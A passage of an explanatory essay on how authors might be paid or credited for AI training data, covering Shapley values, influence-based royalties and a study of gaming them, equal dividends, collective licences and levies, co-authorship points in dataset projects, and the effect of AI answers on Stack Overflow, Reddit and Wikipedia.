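*Designing DSIC Mechanisms for Data Sharing* (Ayyoubzadeh, Shahnazari and colleagues, 2025) defines a person's marginal contribution in the usual way, as the performance of a model trained with their data minus the performance of one trained on everything else. The only grammar of a small language could have a large marginal contribution, but most writing overlaps with what others have written, so its contribution would be small. If a developer paid each author only for their marginal contribution, the developer would keep nearly all of the value.

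The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides all of the earnings among the contributors. Paying each person for their marginal contribution, the amount that would be lost without their text, can leave some of the money unallocated. For example, a chatbot might earn $60 by answering questions about a tax rule that Ana and Ben have each explained, and $40 by answering questions about repairing a loom, which only Chloe has explained. The chatbot needs only one of the two tax explanations, so losing either Ana's or Ben's would not reduce its earnings. Paying for marginal contributions would therefore give Chloe $40, give Ana and Ben nothing, and leave $60 of the $100 unallocated.

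Each person's payment is their Shapley value, which is the average amount they add across the six orders in which the three people could arrive one at a time. Ana arrives before Ben in three of the orders and adds $60 each time. In the other three she adds nothing, so her average is $30, as is Ben's. Chloe adds $40 whenever she arrives. The payments total $100, and Chloe earns the most because nobody else's text can replace hers.

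This solves the problem of the missing $60, but people who contribute common knowledge would still earn little. If 600 people had explained the tax rule, each would get ten cents. It also rewards copying. If Ben posted his explanation again under another name, the $60 would be split three ways, and he would collect $40 while Ana got $20. The web is full of copied text, so a payer would first have to work out who wrote what.

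An exact calculation is also impractical. It requires the value of every possible group of contributors, which means training a separate model for each group, and 20 authors can form more than a million groups. Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues call the exact calculation infeasible in most realistic settings and use estimates instead.

The price a person can demand for their data can also fall when similar people sell theirs. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) analyses this effect in a mathematical model of a market for personal information. Suppose a company wants to know what the tenants of ten identical flats pay in rent. The first tenant might want $50 to tell. Once nine tenants have told, the company can guess the tenth rent almost exactly, so the last tenant has little privacy left to protect and may accept $1. In the model, people can end up selling more of their data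 than is good for them as a group, because each sale gives similar people less reason to refuse.

Their model concerns privacy, and most authors have already published their text, but authors who want to bargain over training face much the same difficulty. A blogger who withholds an essay on bicycle tyres gains no power over the price if 9,999 similar pages remain available.

### Paying by measured influence

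A royalty based on influence would pay more to authors whose work did more to shape a model's answers. Such schemes rely on data attribution to measure that influence. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) describe data attribution as a largely unsolved problem, and note that it also requires details of the training data that commercial developers do not disclose. Links in a chatbot's answers show which pages it looked up, but not which texts it learned from during training.

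During training, each passage pushes the model's parameters in some direction. Many attribution methods compare the direction in which a training passage would push the parameters with the direction in which the newly generated text would. If the two are similar, the passage gets a high influence score.

A payer then has to convert the scores into payments. One proposed rule is to select the k training examples with the highest scores for each generated token and give them equal credit. An author's share of the payment is the number of times the author's examples are selected, divided by the total number of selections.

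Suppose an answer of four tokens earns $1 for contributors and k is five. There are then 20 places, each worth five cents. If a novelist's passages fill two places for the first token, one for the second, none for the third and one for the fourth, she has four places and earns 20 cents. If books that are out of copyright fill ten of the other places, the developer owes nobody for those and keeps 50 cents. The remaining 30 cents go to other authors.

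The developer therefore saves money whenever free text takes a place from an author's text. In November 2026, Keating, Torp and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested in *FU-AUTHOR* whether a developer could make this happen while obeying every rule of the payment scheme. They trained a small model on 20 popular out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg. They treated five as free and the other 15 as the work of authors who were owed money, and repeated the test with five different divisions of the books.

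An independent party measured influence with two methods, TRAK and LoGra. The imagined developer could not inspect or alter these methods and could only choose how to continue training its own model. In one version, it trained the model further on the authors' books. In a combined version, it also made the model worse at predicting the free books. The table shows the average results.

| Model | Authors' share of $1 under TRAK | Authors' share of $1 under LoGra | Characters predicted correctly in the authors' books |
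|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $0.72 | $0.72 | 68.1% |
| Further training on the authors' books | $0.65 | $0.67 | 60.5% |
| Combined version, mild | $0.47 | $0.61 | 58.0% |
| Combined version, strong | $0.26 | $0.60 | 48.4% |

The authors had 15 of the 20 books, so an equal sum per book would have given them $0.75, about what they were paid under the original model. Further training on their work lowered their pay a little. The strong combined version cut it by nearly two thirds under TRAK but by a sixth under LoGra. Some losses were much larger than the average. Under TRAK, the author who lost the largest proportion went from 13 cents to one cent.

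The model still imitated the authors. Keating and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which of the 20 books each generated passage sounded like. GPT-4o chose the right book for 67% of the original model's passages and 82% of the strong combined version's.

Their explanation is that further training on a passage hardly changes the parameters once the model has learned it well, because the model already predicts it correctly. A poorly learned passage still changes them a lot and can receive a higher score. Under a method with this flaw, an author may earn less because the developer has made thorough use of the author's work.

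The strong version reduced accuracy on the authors' books from 68.1% to 48.4%, and few companies would do that much damage to a model they sell in order to save on royalties. Even the mild version reduced accuracy by ten percentage points. Keating and colleagues tested only two methods, on novels, plays and other literary works in English, and their model had about 11 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial one. They do not conclude that every attribution scheme must fail.

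The disagreement between TRAK and LoGra may matter more in practice than the risk of cheating. For the same strongly altered model, one method gave the authors $0.26 and the other $0.60. Authors and developers would each have reason to argue for the method that favoured them, and there would be no known correct answer to settle the dispute.

### Equal dividends and the size of the pool

A data dividend pays everyone who qualifies the same amount, so each person's share depends mostly on how many people qualify. Suppose, for illustration, that AI companies paid $10 billion a year into a common pool. That would come to $10 a year each for a billion people who have written something online, or $100,000 a year each for 100,000 professional authors.

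The larger payment could change an author's life, but only if the organisers excluded almost everyone whose text the model learned from. With the smaller payment, they could recognise all of these people, and each would receive about the price of a sandwich and a coffee in many rich countries. Checking a billion identities and sending a billion payments would use up part of that money. If the organisers skipped the checks and paid every adult, the dividend would be a small public benefit that also went to people who had written nothing.

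Supporters of an equal dividend can reply that it is the most honest option because a text's influence is so hard to measure, and that nobody can raise their share by flooding the web with copies. But a scientist who spent years correcting Wikipedia would get as much as someone who posted one joke, and a person who stopped writing would lose nothing. Whether an equal dividend is fair can therefore depend on whether people are paid as common owners or for their effort.

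The size of the pool is a separate question. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM Should Be Its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. Even assuming deliberately low wages, the text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models on it.

Hiring people to write a training set of 7.5 trillion English words would cost a developer roughly $112 billion, or 75 times the Anthropic settlement. This estimate assumes that they write a thousand words an hour and earn $15 an hour, the median wage of the American data workers in the union survey.

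Such figures show how much work developers get without paying for it, but not what the text would sell for. Nobody would pay for the ten thousandth page about bicycle tyres, and many of the writers have been rewarded in other ways, such as a salary, book sales or the pleasure of arguing. The cost of rewriting everything is a very high estimate of what developers owe, and the sum of everyone's marginal contributions is a very low one. Where an actual payment falls between them will probably depend on the law and the parties' bargaining power.

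### Bargaining together, levies and shared funds

Authors have more power if they bargain together. If all ten tenants in the earlier example refuse to name a rent until the company pays each of them $50, the company can't use nine answers to guess the tenth. Wührl and colleagues support collective bargaining for authors, and observe that authors can earn money from a blanket licence, which covers many works for one fee, without a detailed measure of influence. The group still has to choose a rule for sharing the fee, but a simple rule is enough if its members accept it.

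In Britain, the Copyright Licensing Agency has been developing a collective AI licence for books, journals and magazines with separate bodies for publishers and authors, and aimed to launch it in the third quarter of 2025. In evidence to the UK Parliament, the agency's Serena Dederding said that direct deals tend to be between larger developers and larger publishers, and that many other rights holders cannot reach the market. Compare the Cloud's *Publishers launch collective AI licensing scheme* describes the licence's first stage, in which publishers opt in and AI companies can then obtain their works through an online store for a fee.

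Collective licensing works only if authors can withhold something developers need. If courts allow developers to train on any book they have lawfully bought, a developer may prefer to buy one copy of each title instead of a licence. Authors would still have some leverage with unpublished work and in countries with stricter laws. Another limit is that collecting societies serve their members, and a person who answered plumbing questions on a forum for ten years probably has no society to join.

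A levy is a charge set by law, so it does not need authors' agreement or a victory in court. Several European countries already add a small charge to the price of devices and blank media that people use to copy music and films, and pass the money to artists. *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (Senftleben, 2023) proposes a similar levy on AI systems, with the proceeds going to social and cultural funds for human authors. Sadeddine and colleagues mention a milder precedent, an EU law that helps press publishers negotiate payment from search engines that show extracts of their articles. A levy would reach developers who refuse to negotiate, but it would also take away authors' power to refuse, which would be bad for the 79% of Australian authors who would refuse at any price.

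A levy or licence fee can also pay for shared resources instead of individual payments. If a million Wikipedia editors were each owed $10, the same $10 million could employ 200 people for a year at $50,000 each to maintain the software, check sources or build dictionaries for languages that have few. That is probably a better use of the money when each contributor's share would be trivial. But a novelist who loses commissions to a chatbot needs an income, which shared resources would not give her. She has reason to insist on individual payment, and a register of books makes this more practical for novelists than for the writers of a billion forum posts.

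## Co-authorship and named credit

Many researchers who collect data in small languages have little money to pay contributors, so they instead offer anyone who contributes enough named authorship of the paper that presents the data. This costs the organisers almost nothing. For a student applying for a doctorate, it can be worth more than a few hundred dollars, because universities consider publications when admitting students and hiring staff.

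### How points lead to authorship

Ninety strangers in a dozen countries who write a paper together need a rule for who did enough to be an author, whereas three friends could settle it informally. Several open projects have used points to decide.

Cahyawijaya, Aji and colleagues (2022) announced in their call for contributors to *NusaCrowd* that anyone who earned 10 points would be eligible for co-authorship. They wanted to bring together datasets in Indonesia's languages, because many of these datasets were hard to find or had never been released. A contributor earned 2 points for registering a public dataset, usually 3 for writing the code to load it in a standard format, and 1 for reporting a dataset that its owners had kept private. The organisers updated a public table of everyone's points each week.

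Later projects borrowed the idea. *SEACrowd* (Lovenia, Mahendra and colleagues, 2024) did the same work for all of Southeast Asia and required 20 points for co-authorship. *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) required 10 from contributors, who built tests of text embeddings, the lists of numbers that programs use to compare the meanings of texts. *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?* (Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues, 2025) required 200 from people who took or checked photographs for SEA-VL, a collection of captioned images of Southeast Asian life.

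| Project | Points needed | One way to earn them | Extra points for rarer languages or countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| NusaCrowd | 10 | Register five ordinary datasets | 2 or 3 per dataset |
| SEACrowd | 20 | Register ten ordinary datasets | 1 or 2 per dataset |
| MMTEB | 10 | Add two datasets, each in one new language | 4 per new language |
| SEA-VL | 200 | Submit 100 photographs from Indonesia | 1 or 2 per photograph |

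SEA-VL's point threshold is 20 times MMTEB's, but each point takes much less work. Someone could also reach the threshold by checking 200 of other people's photographs.

Points can also determine the order of names. Readers usually assume that the first author did the most, and in some fields the last author is the senior person who led the work. The SEA-VL organisers ranked authors by points and let those with the most choose whether to come first or last. Ranking by points gives people a reason to keep contributing after they pass the threshold, though probably a weak one if they can only move from sixtieth place to fiftieth.

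Organisers must judge how many points each kind of work is worth. On SEA-VL, a photograph earned 2 to 4 points, while running experiments or writing part of the paper earned at least 100, with no upper limit. The organisers gave these tasks to selected people who had computing equipment or experience of writing papers. Someone in rural Laos with a good phone camera could become an author, but was unlikely to be first author.

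### Extra points for rare languages

An organiser who gives the same credit for every dataset will mostly get datasets in languages that already have many. Bonus points can change this, as NusaCrowd's rules show. A collection of Indonesian film reviews labelled by sentiment earned only the basic 2 points for registration. A speech recognition dataset in a little-studied local language earned 9: 2 for registration, 3 for the language, 2 for an uncommon task and 2 for including sound. That single dataset left its contributor one point short of authorship. The organisers halved the score if nobody had checked a dataset's machine-made labels, which reduced the temptation to submit machine-translated data in a rare language.

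SEACrowd recorded 498 datasets covering nearly 1,000 languages. There was no version of the project without bonuses, so nobody can tell how many of those languages the bonuses added. SEA-VL allows a rough check because its organisers published both the points for each country and the number of photographs they accepted.

| Points per photograph | Countries | Photographs needed for authorship | Accepted photographs | Accepted per million people |
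|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Indonesia, Singapore, Philippines | 100 | 5,327 | 13 |
| 3 | Thailand, Malaysia, Vietnam | 67 | 2,000 | 10 |
| 4 | Brunei, Laos, Cambodia, Myanmar, Timor-Leste | 50 | 1,035 | 12 |

(Some photographs count for more than one country.)

The countries with the largest bonus have 12% of the region's people and supplied 12% of the photographs. They might have supplied far fewer without the bonus. Myanmar, at 4 points, has half the population of the Philippines, at 2 points, but supplied slightly more photographs. However, Singapore, with six million people and no bonus, supplied 1,542 photographs, while Timor-Leste, with the highest bonus, supplied 12. Extra points help only if someone in the country has heard of the project and wants to co-author a research paper. Nearly half of SEA-VL's authors came from Indonesia.

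Offering authorship also produced a fairly small collection of 8,018 accepted photographs, whereas an automated search of existing web collections found 1.28 million images at lower cost. People who checked samples judged about 85% of the automatically collected images relevant to the region. For photographs, human contributors may therefore be most useful where few suitable images are available online.

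### At the threshold and below it

Enevoldsen and colleagues list the points of all 97 contributors to MMTEB. Seventeen finished with exactly 10, the threshold for co-authorship. Ten had 6 or fewer, and nobody had 7, 8 or 9.

This pattern arises partly because most tasks earned an even number of points, which made totals of 7 and 9 unlikely. Organisers also agreed points for writing and coordination with the people concerned, and may have rounded up to 10 for someone who had clearly helped enough. Still, a contributor with 8 points could reach 10 by reviewing one more submission, and it seems that everyone in that position got there. A threshold encourages people to reach it but gives them much less reason to continue, and the person with 597 points received the same title of author as the seventeen with 10.

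People who fall short of co-authorship usually get a smaller form of credit. SEA-VL thanked them in the acknowledgements. MMTEB left them off the author list but kept their usernames and points in an appendix. An acknowledgement doesn't appear in someone's list of publications. On SEA-VL, a person who submitted 99 photographs from Indonesia and did nothing else would have had 198 points and would not have been a co-author. Missing a deadline can also keep someone off the author list. SEACrowd recorded late submissions but gave no points for them.

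Contributors who are promised co-authorship also bear the risk that reviewers will reject the paper. The NusaCrowd organisers promised co-authorship on a paper they had not yet submitted to a conference. A translator who is paid ten cents a sentence keeps the money even if the paper is rejected.

### An experiment with economists

These projects offered everyone the same credit, so its effect cannot be separated from the enthusiasm of the people who joined. Chen, Farzan and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of credit directly in *Motivating Experts to Contribute to Digital Public Goods*. They emailed nearly 4,000 academic economists, asking each to comment on Wikipedia articles close to their own research, and randomly assigned the version each economist received. Some versions mentioned that the articles were likely to cite the economist's work, and some of these also promised public acknowledgement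 of the contribution. The number of readers given for the articles also varied.

When the email did not mention citations or acknowledgement, 45% of economists expressed interest. Mentioning the likely citation made them 13% more likely to do so. That is a useful gain for one extra sentence, but the high initial interest suggests that many experts will consider helping if someone asks them about a subject they know.

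When economists were asked to comment on articles, the best predictors of long, useful comments were a close match between the article and the economist's research, the economist's reputation, and the promise of public acknowledgement. An organiser with limited time might therefore do better to find the right expert for each task than to devise a more elaborate reward.

The result applies to authorship only by analogy. A citation brings readers to work an economist has already published, while co-authorship adds a new publication. The hope of a citation can also distort the work, because it gives an economist a reason to recommend her own papers. A dataset author has no comparable reason to favour one translation over another.

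### Money or authorship in INCLUDE-2.0

Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) let contributors to *INCLUDE-2.0* choose their reward. The benchmark contains more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions from school, university, professional and licensing exams. It covers 91 languages, 32 of them African, and about 78% of the data is new.

The project needed local contributors because models are least accurate on facts recorded only in local sources. The four commercial models the researchers tested scored 14.5 percentage points lower on facts found mainly in local sources, such as details of traditional instruments, than on well-documented facts about the same kinds of places. As a group, the models did no better than guessing, in both English and the original language, on 34% of the questions about regional facts from Ghana and 30% of those from Nigeria, compared with 13.6% across all countries.

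Anyone who supplied new questions could take either money or co-authorship. The money depended on how many questions they delivered with answers.

| Question pairs delivered | Base rate per pair |
|---|---|
| 300 to 500 | $0.50 |
| 501 to 800 | $0.60 |
| 801 to 1,200 | $0.65 |
| 1,201 to 2,000 | $0.70 |
| Above 2,000 | $50 for each further 1,000 pairs |

Two additions could raise the payment. Exams that someone had to parse by hand, separating the questions and answers before extraction, earned another $0.05 a pair. Contributors then received an extra 5% if their questions covered one or two subject areas, or 10% if they covered more. For up to 2,000 pairs, the formula is:

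payment = number of pairs × (base rate + parsing bonus) × subject multiplier

Suppose a teacher delivers 1,000 pairs that need manual parsing, all from history and biology. She earns 1,000 × ($0.65 + $0.05) × 1.05 = $735. If she replaces some of them with law questions, the multiplier rises to 1.10 and she earns $770.

Whether $735 is good pay depends on how long the work takes. At two minutes a pair, she would need about 33 hours and earn $22 an hour, but at five minutes a pair she would earn less than $9 an hour.

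The formula has odd jumps because each higher rate applies to the whole delivery. With manual parsing and at most two subjects, a contributor earns $288.75 for 500 pairs and $341.93 for 501, so the last pair adds about $53. Each pair after the 2,000th adds five cents, which makes sense for a project that values having many languages over having many questions in one. But the formula has no bonus for rare languages, so a thousand questions in Spanish earn as much as a thousand in Jju, a Nigerian language in which exams are presumably much harder to find.

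The table also has no rate for fewer than 300 pairs. Several small languages have about that many, including Ekpeye with 300 questions, Igala with 303 and Embu with 294. Contributors may have stopped once they qualified for payment, much as MMTEB's contributors stopped at 10 points, or they may have run out of exams.

Romanou and colleagues do not report how many people chose each reward. They list 11 people in a first group of authors and about 30 in a second, but do not identify which of them gave up money for authorship. A teacher who turns down $735 for a place on the paper shows that the place is worth at least $735 to her, so a table of such choices by country and occupation would show who values authorship and roughly how much.

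### Prizes and authorship together

An organiser can offer both money and co-authorship. The best-known example is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test of very difficult questions from many academic fields. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI offered $500,000 in prizes: $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question they accepted could also become a co-author. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, and the finished test has 2,500 questions.

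There were only 550 prizes, so most accepted questions earned no money, but every contributor with an accepted question was guaranteed authorship. One accepted question was enough for authorship, so the prizes were the main reason to write a second or spend another week improving the first. The prizes could also attract a retired engineer or a doctor with no use for a publication.

Offering both money and authorship does not fix a badly chosen target. Leading models had to fail a question before experts reviewed it, which is close to the rule that led SOOHAK's mathematicians towards obscure topics. The rule can also let through questions whose official answers are wrong, because models that answer them correctly are marked wrong. Contributors can then earn money and authorship for the mistake unless a reviewer catches it.

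### When a name on the paper is worth little, or a risk

Authorship is worth most to people whose next job depends on publications. A farmer who speaks fluent Gondi has no academic CV, and being named in an English-language conference paper will not bring him any income. Projects that offer only authorship therefore tend to recruit students and researchers who speak the language, and miss other speakers who may know it better.

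The offer of co-authorship can attract people who want publications to more than one project. At least six names appear on the author lists of both SEA-VL and INCLUDE-2.0, which had different organisers.

Authorship is worth less to each contributor when the author list is long. SEA-VL's paper has about 90 authors and MMTEB's has more than 80. The usual short citation for SEA-VL includes only Cahyawijaya's name. Each author can still list the publication in full, but an employer cannot tell from the author list whether a candidate designed the project or took some of the photographs. A table of contributions in the paper's appendix partly solves this problem if employers read it.

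Some contributors have good reason to avoid being named. *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026) considers how researchers might collect recordings from LGBTQIA+ speakers. Naming these speakers as co-authors would publicly identify them as LGBTQIA+, which can put them in danger. An author also cannot easily withdraw from a published paper if the political situation in their country gets worse.

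Other contributors may welcome this publicity. Sheppard and colleagues describe StammerTalk, a project in which people who stutter recorded their speech and argued for making the recordings public. Both speakers and researchers said afterwards that the work had made them feel empowered. Sheppard and colleagues therefore treat acknowledgement as a personal choice, which could include pay, authorship or neither. Pseudonyms would help some contributors, although a voice can identify a speaker even without a name.

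### Broken promises of credit

Contributors can also go uncredited for their work. For *Building Better* (2024), Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad surveyed people who work on language technology for languages with little data. They received 81 responses between June and October 2024, mostly from people who had created, collected or annotated data.

More than 67% of respondents, or about 55 people if all 81 answered the question, said they had gone without proper credit at least once. Credit included payment for a long annotation task as well as a part in writing the paper, so the figure covers more than missing authorship. It also does not show what share of projects treat people badly, because one bad experience in a long career was enough to count.

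The 40% who reported negative experiences are a share of the respondents who had spent between a day and more than a month annotating, not of all 81. Ousidhoum and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may be biased, and people with a grievance had more reason to fill in the form, so the survey is most useful as a record of what can go wrong.

Some junior researchers joined online communities because organisers told them membership was prestigious and would look good on their CVs. Others were offered company merchandise for months of work. Both small research groups and large technology companies told some contributors that helping speakers of their own language should be reward enough. Researchers also described prominent colleagues who took first authorship of papers to which they had contributed little or nothing.

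These appeals work because many contributors care. Sixty per cent of respondents wanted to build technology for their own languages. An organiser who knows this can recruit them with a vague promise of credit, and volunteers who have already worked for three weeks may be reluctant to ask what that promise meant.

Ousidhoum and colleagues recommend that companies and laboratories pay annotators properly, for example under legally binding contracts, and that everyone agree on fair rules for authorship before the work starts. They also recommend telling annotators early that they can take a larger part and become co-authors. Annotators might choose examples that make sense in their culture, explain a model's errors in their language, or describe how the annotation went. A native speaker without a computer science degree could do much of this, and would probably do it better than the person who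 designed the model.

The points-based projects meet the demand for clear rules better than most, since contributors can work out on the first day how much work authorship will require. Points don't help someone who needs income, however. INCLUDE-2.0 offered money, but only to contributors who gave up authorship. SOOHAK comes closer to the recommendation because its contributors could take payment, authorship or both, although they received neither for a rejected question, even if they had spent two days on it.

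## Source credit in AI answers

People who join a dataset project can agree on credit before they start. A programmer who explained an error message on a public forum in 2015 had no such agreement, and no AI company will list millions of forum users as authors. The most she can hope for is that a chatbot will credit her, or at least the forum, when it uses her explanation.

### When a chatbot can name its source

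When a model answers from its training, it usually can't identify the page a piece of information came from, because training keeps no record of which page changed which parameters. Data attribution methods, which estimate how training data influenced an output, are still too unreliable to identify the source. If thousands of pages explain the same error message, there may be no single source to name.

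Crediting sources is easier when a chatbot looks up pages while it answers. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, software searches for pages that match the question and passes their text to the model, which bases its answer on them. Because the software selected the pages, it can link to them.

The links can still credit the wrong page. Sadeddine and colleagues point out that a chatbot may cite a site that took its information from somebody else, or attribute a claim to a page that doesn't contain it. A blogger who spends a month testing bicycle tyres can lose the credit to a news site that summarised her results.

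Even a correct link usually names the site, not the writer. Someone who sees "Wikipedia" under an answer has to open the article, and then its editing history, to find out who wrote the sentence. This matters most to people who write to build a reputation. As Wührl and colleagues observe, nobody can become known as an expert through work that carries someone else's name or no name.

### What a link can bring

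An AI answer can credit a source by showing its name, but the source's site gains a reader only if someone clicks through. A new contributor also has to find something to add or correct and take the trouble to do it. A donor has to care enough about the site to pay for something that is free.

Public sites depend on these visits. Someone searching for an answer finds a page and notices a mistake or a question she can answer. Her contribution makes the site more useful, which attracts more visitors, and their votes, thanks or numbers show her that people read what she wrote. The visits also bring in donations or advertising income. When a chatbot uses her work to answer a question directly, the reader doesn't visit the site, so she loses her audience and the site loses a chance to recruit the next contributor. Google created the same problem before chatbots did, by answering questions with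 extracts from Wikipedia.

Few people click on the sources of an AI answer. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, they clicked on a link inside it 1% of the time and on an ordinary search result 8% of the time. Without a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result 15% of the time. Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of question than for others, so the summaries may not explain the whole difference in clicks on ordinary results.

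If one visitor in a thousand became a contributor, a million searches without summaries would produce 150,000 visits and 150 contributors across all the sites involved. With summaries, they would produce at most 90,000 visits and 90 contributors, only ten of whom would arrive through the summaries' own links. Those links would therefore replace only a small part of the visits and contributors lost to summaries.

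### The decline of Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions without pay, and its answers helped train ChatGPT. Weekly posts fell from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, and then to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites to separate ChatGPT's effect from the older decline. Two were programming sites for Russian and Chinese users, who had no official access to ChatGPT. The other two covered mathematics, which ChatGPT still handled poorly. Stack Overflow's activity fell by 25% relative to the other sites within six months, or 15% on average over the period. The researchers regard the 25% as a minimum because ChatGPT probably reduced activity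 on the comparison sites too.

Users of every experience level posted less, and the remaining posts received about the same votes as before.

The decline has since become far steeper. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these counts of new questions from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
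| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The counts leave out deleted questions and can change later. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reported a July count that had fallen to 1,175 by October. Corrections of this size do not change the overall picture.

ChatGPT can't have caused the first half of the decline. Programmers in an online discussion that KIberblick describes blamed a harsh tone towards beginners and moderators who closed questions quickly. But the site took almost nine years to lose 47% of its monthly questions and then less than four to lose 99% of the rest. An unfriendly culture could hardly have caused such a sharp acceleration alone, although it may have made people quicker to leave once they had an alternative. The comparison with other sites covers only the first six months, so nobody has measured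 how much of the later collapse AI caused.

Stack Overflow has replied that it is not dying. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company reports that 64% of respondents to its developer survey visit less often for simple questions, but that developers also ask more advanced questions and come to check AI answers. More than 30,000 people took the survey, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), though programmers who have abandoned the site were probably less likely to respond. The company also sells its data to AI developers and runs a private version of its service for businesses. That income can keep the company going, but it doesn't bring the volunteers any readers. Developer Story, a profile that Stack Overflow brought back in September 2026, is a better offer to them because it lets programmers show their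 contributions to employers.

### Reddit and Wikipedia

Reddit, a large collection of discussion forums, did not see the same decline. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) compared 26 practical advice forums, on subjects such as law and computer trouble, with 90 hobby forums, on subjects such as knitting and houseplants. They counted posts from December 2022 to May 2023 and in the same months a year earlier. Relative to the hobby forums, posts to the advice forums rose by about 5%, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%.

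Machine-written posts could have hidden a drop in human-written ones. Ibrahim and Zaki ran AI-text detectors on hundreds of thousands of posts and comments from before ChatGPT and from 2024 and 2025. The share of machine-written posts had risen only two to three percentage points more in the advice forums than in the hobby forums, and there was no such difference for comments.

They also repeated their comparison at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and often found "effects" as large as those in published studies, because different kinds of forum were already growing or shrinking at different rates. For example, posts to forums for idle curiosity fell by 18% after ChatGPT's release, but these forums had already been shrinking by about 18% a year. Ibrahim and Zaki criticise the Stack Overflow study on similar grounds: comparing the site with other websites can make a problem specific to Stack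 Overflow look like an effect of ChatGPT. This is a fair objection to the exact figure of 25%, but it doesn't explain why the remaining questions then almost disappeared.

The difference may exist because people go to Reddit for company as well as answers. Ibrahim and Zaki attribute this explanation to Burtch, Lee and Chen, who found no decline in Reddit's forums for software developers either. Someone who asks how to deal with a landlord may want to hear from a person who has had the same landlord, whereas a programmer with an error message usually just wants to fix it.

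AI answers can send people to online discussions. Ibrahim and Zaki cite a 2026 study by Zhang, Cui and Zhang, which found that Google's AI summaries increased comments by 12% in Reddit communities that Google indexes, with no detectable change in posts. Readers who arrived from Google may have joined existing conversations without starting new ones. This is the best evidence that an AI answer can bring in contributors, although leaving a comment on Reddit takes only seconds.

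Wikipedia has lost readers, but there is less evidence that it has lost editors. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs it, reported in October 2025 that human page views over the previous few months were roughly 8% lower than in the same months of 2024, after excluding visits by bots disguised as people. It attributed the decline to AI answers and social media. Ibrahim and Zaki cite a 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues that found ChatGPT had only limited effects on editing.

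Wikipedia can lose readers without losing editors at the same time, because someone who has edited it for fifteen years doesn't need Google to find it. It would first lose people who would have started editing after coming across a mistake, and that loss could take years to reduce the total number of editors. Editors can also keep improving an encyclopedia that has fewer readers, whereas contributors to a question-and-answer site have nothing to answer once people stop asking questions.

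### Could volunteers move on to harder questions?

If AI answers the easy questions, volunteers have more time for the hard ones. *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* (Gans, 2024) uses a mathematical model to argue that this could maintain the supply of training data. In the model, volunteers want questions answered but would rather someone else answered them. Each volunteer who sees a question compares the benefit of answering it now with the benefit of leaving it to the next person.

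Suppose a volunteer values an answer at 10 points whoever writes it, and gets another 2 points of satisfaction or reputation from writing it herself. Writing an answer takes 4 points of effort plus an extra amount that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Volunteers see the question one at a time, and each delay reduces the value of an eventual answer by 10%. Gans's equations then imply that volunteers answer when the extra effort is at most 1.8 points. If AI takes every question that needs less than 1 point of extra effort, the limit rises to 2.4, because each volunteer knows that the next person is now less likely to answer and so has more reason to do it herself.

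In the same example, volunteers answer harder questions than before, but fewer of them. They used to answer questions with extra costs from 0 to 1.8, a range of 1.8, and now answer those from 1 to 2.4, a range of 1.4. The total range of answered questions grows only because Gans counts the ones AI answers. If AI can handle everything volunteers were willing to answer, they stop contributing altogether. In Gans's model this is harmless, since users get more answers than before. That may be true of old problems, but a new version of a programming tool creates problems that no existing answer covers. KIberblick considers it an open question whether language models can learn enough about new tools from manuals and code alone.

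Gans deduced this result from assumptions rather than measuring it. Gans assumes that people post a question publicly when AI fails to answer it, that the site can pay its bills, and that volunteers get as much satisfaction from answering as before. Gans acknowledges that a site that depends on advertising might close if it loses too many visitors, and that volunteers might resent giving free training data to commercial companies. An AI company could then pay for answers. But payment would also give each volunteer a reason to wait, because she would expect someone else to answer soon, so it would achieve less than the company might hope.

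Later data partly support the model. For *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to rate the difficulty of 54,600 Stack Overflow questions, mainly about the programming language Python. The share of basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%.

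These are shares of a rapidly shrinking total. If the same percentages held for the whole site, the number of advanced questions fell 86%, from about 16,400 in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025. Basic questions fell by an even larger percentage. People may be asking AI the hard questions too, or they may no longer expect anyone on the site to answer.

The second explanation would be more worrying if experts are leaving. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a study in which Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months. Those with the highest reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar declines at every level of experience, so the two studies differ on whether experts are especially likely to leave. Neither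 study gives much support to the hope that experts would stay to answer the harder questions.

### Software maintainers who live on attention

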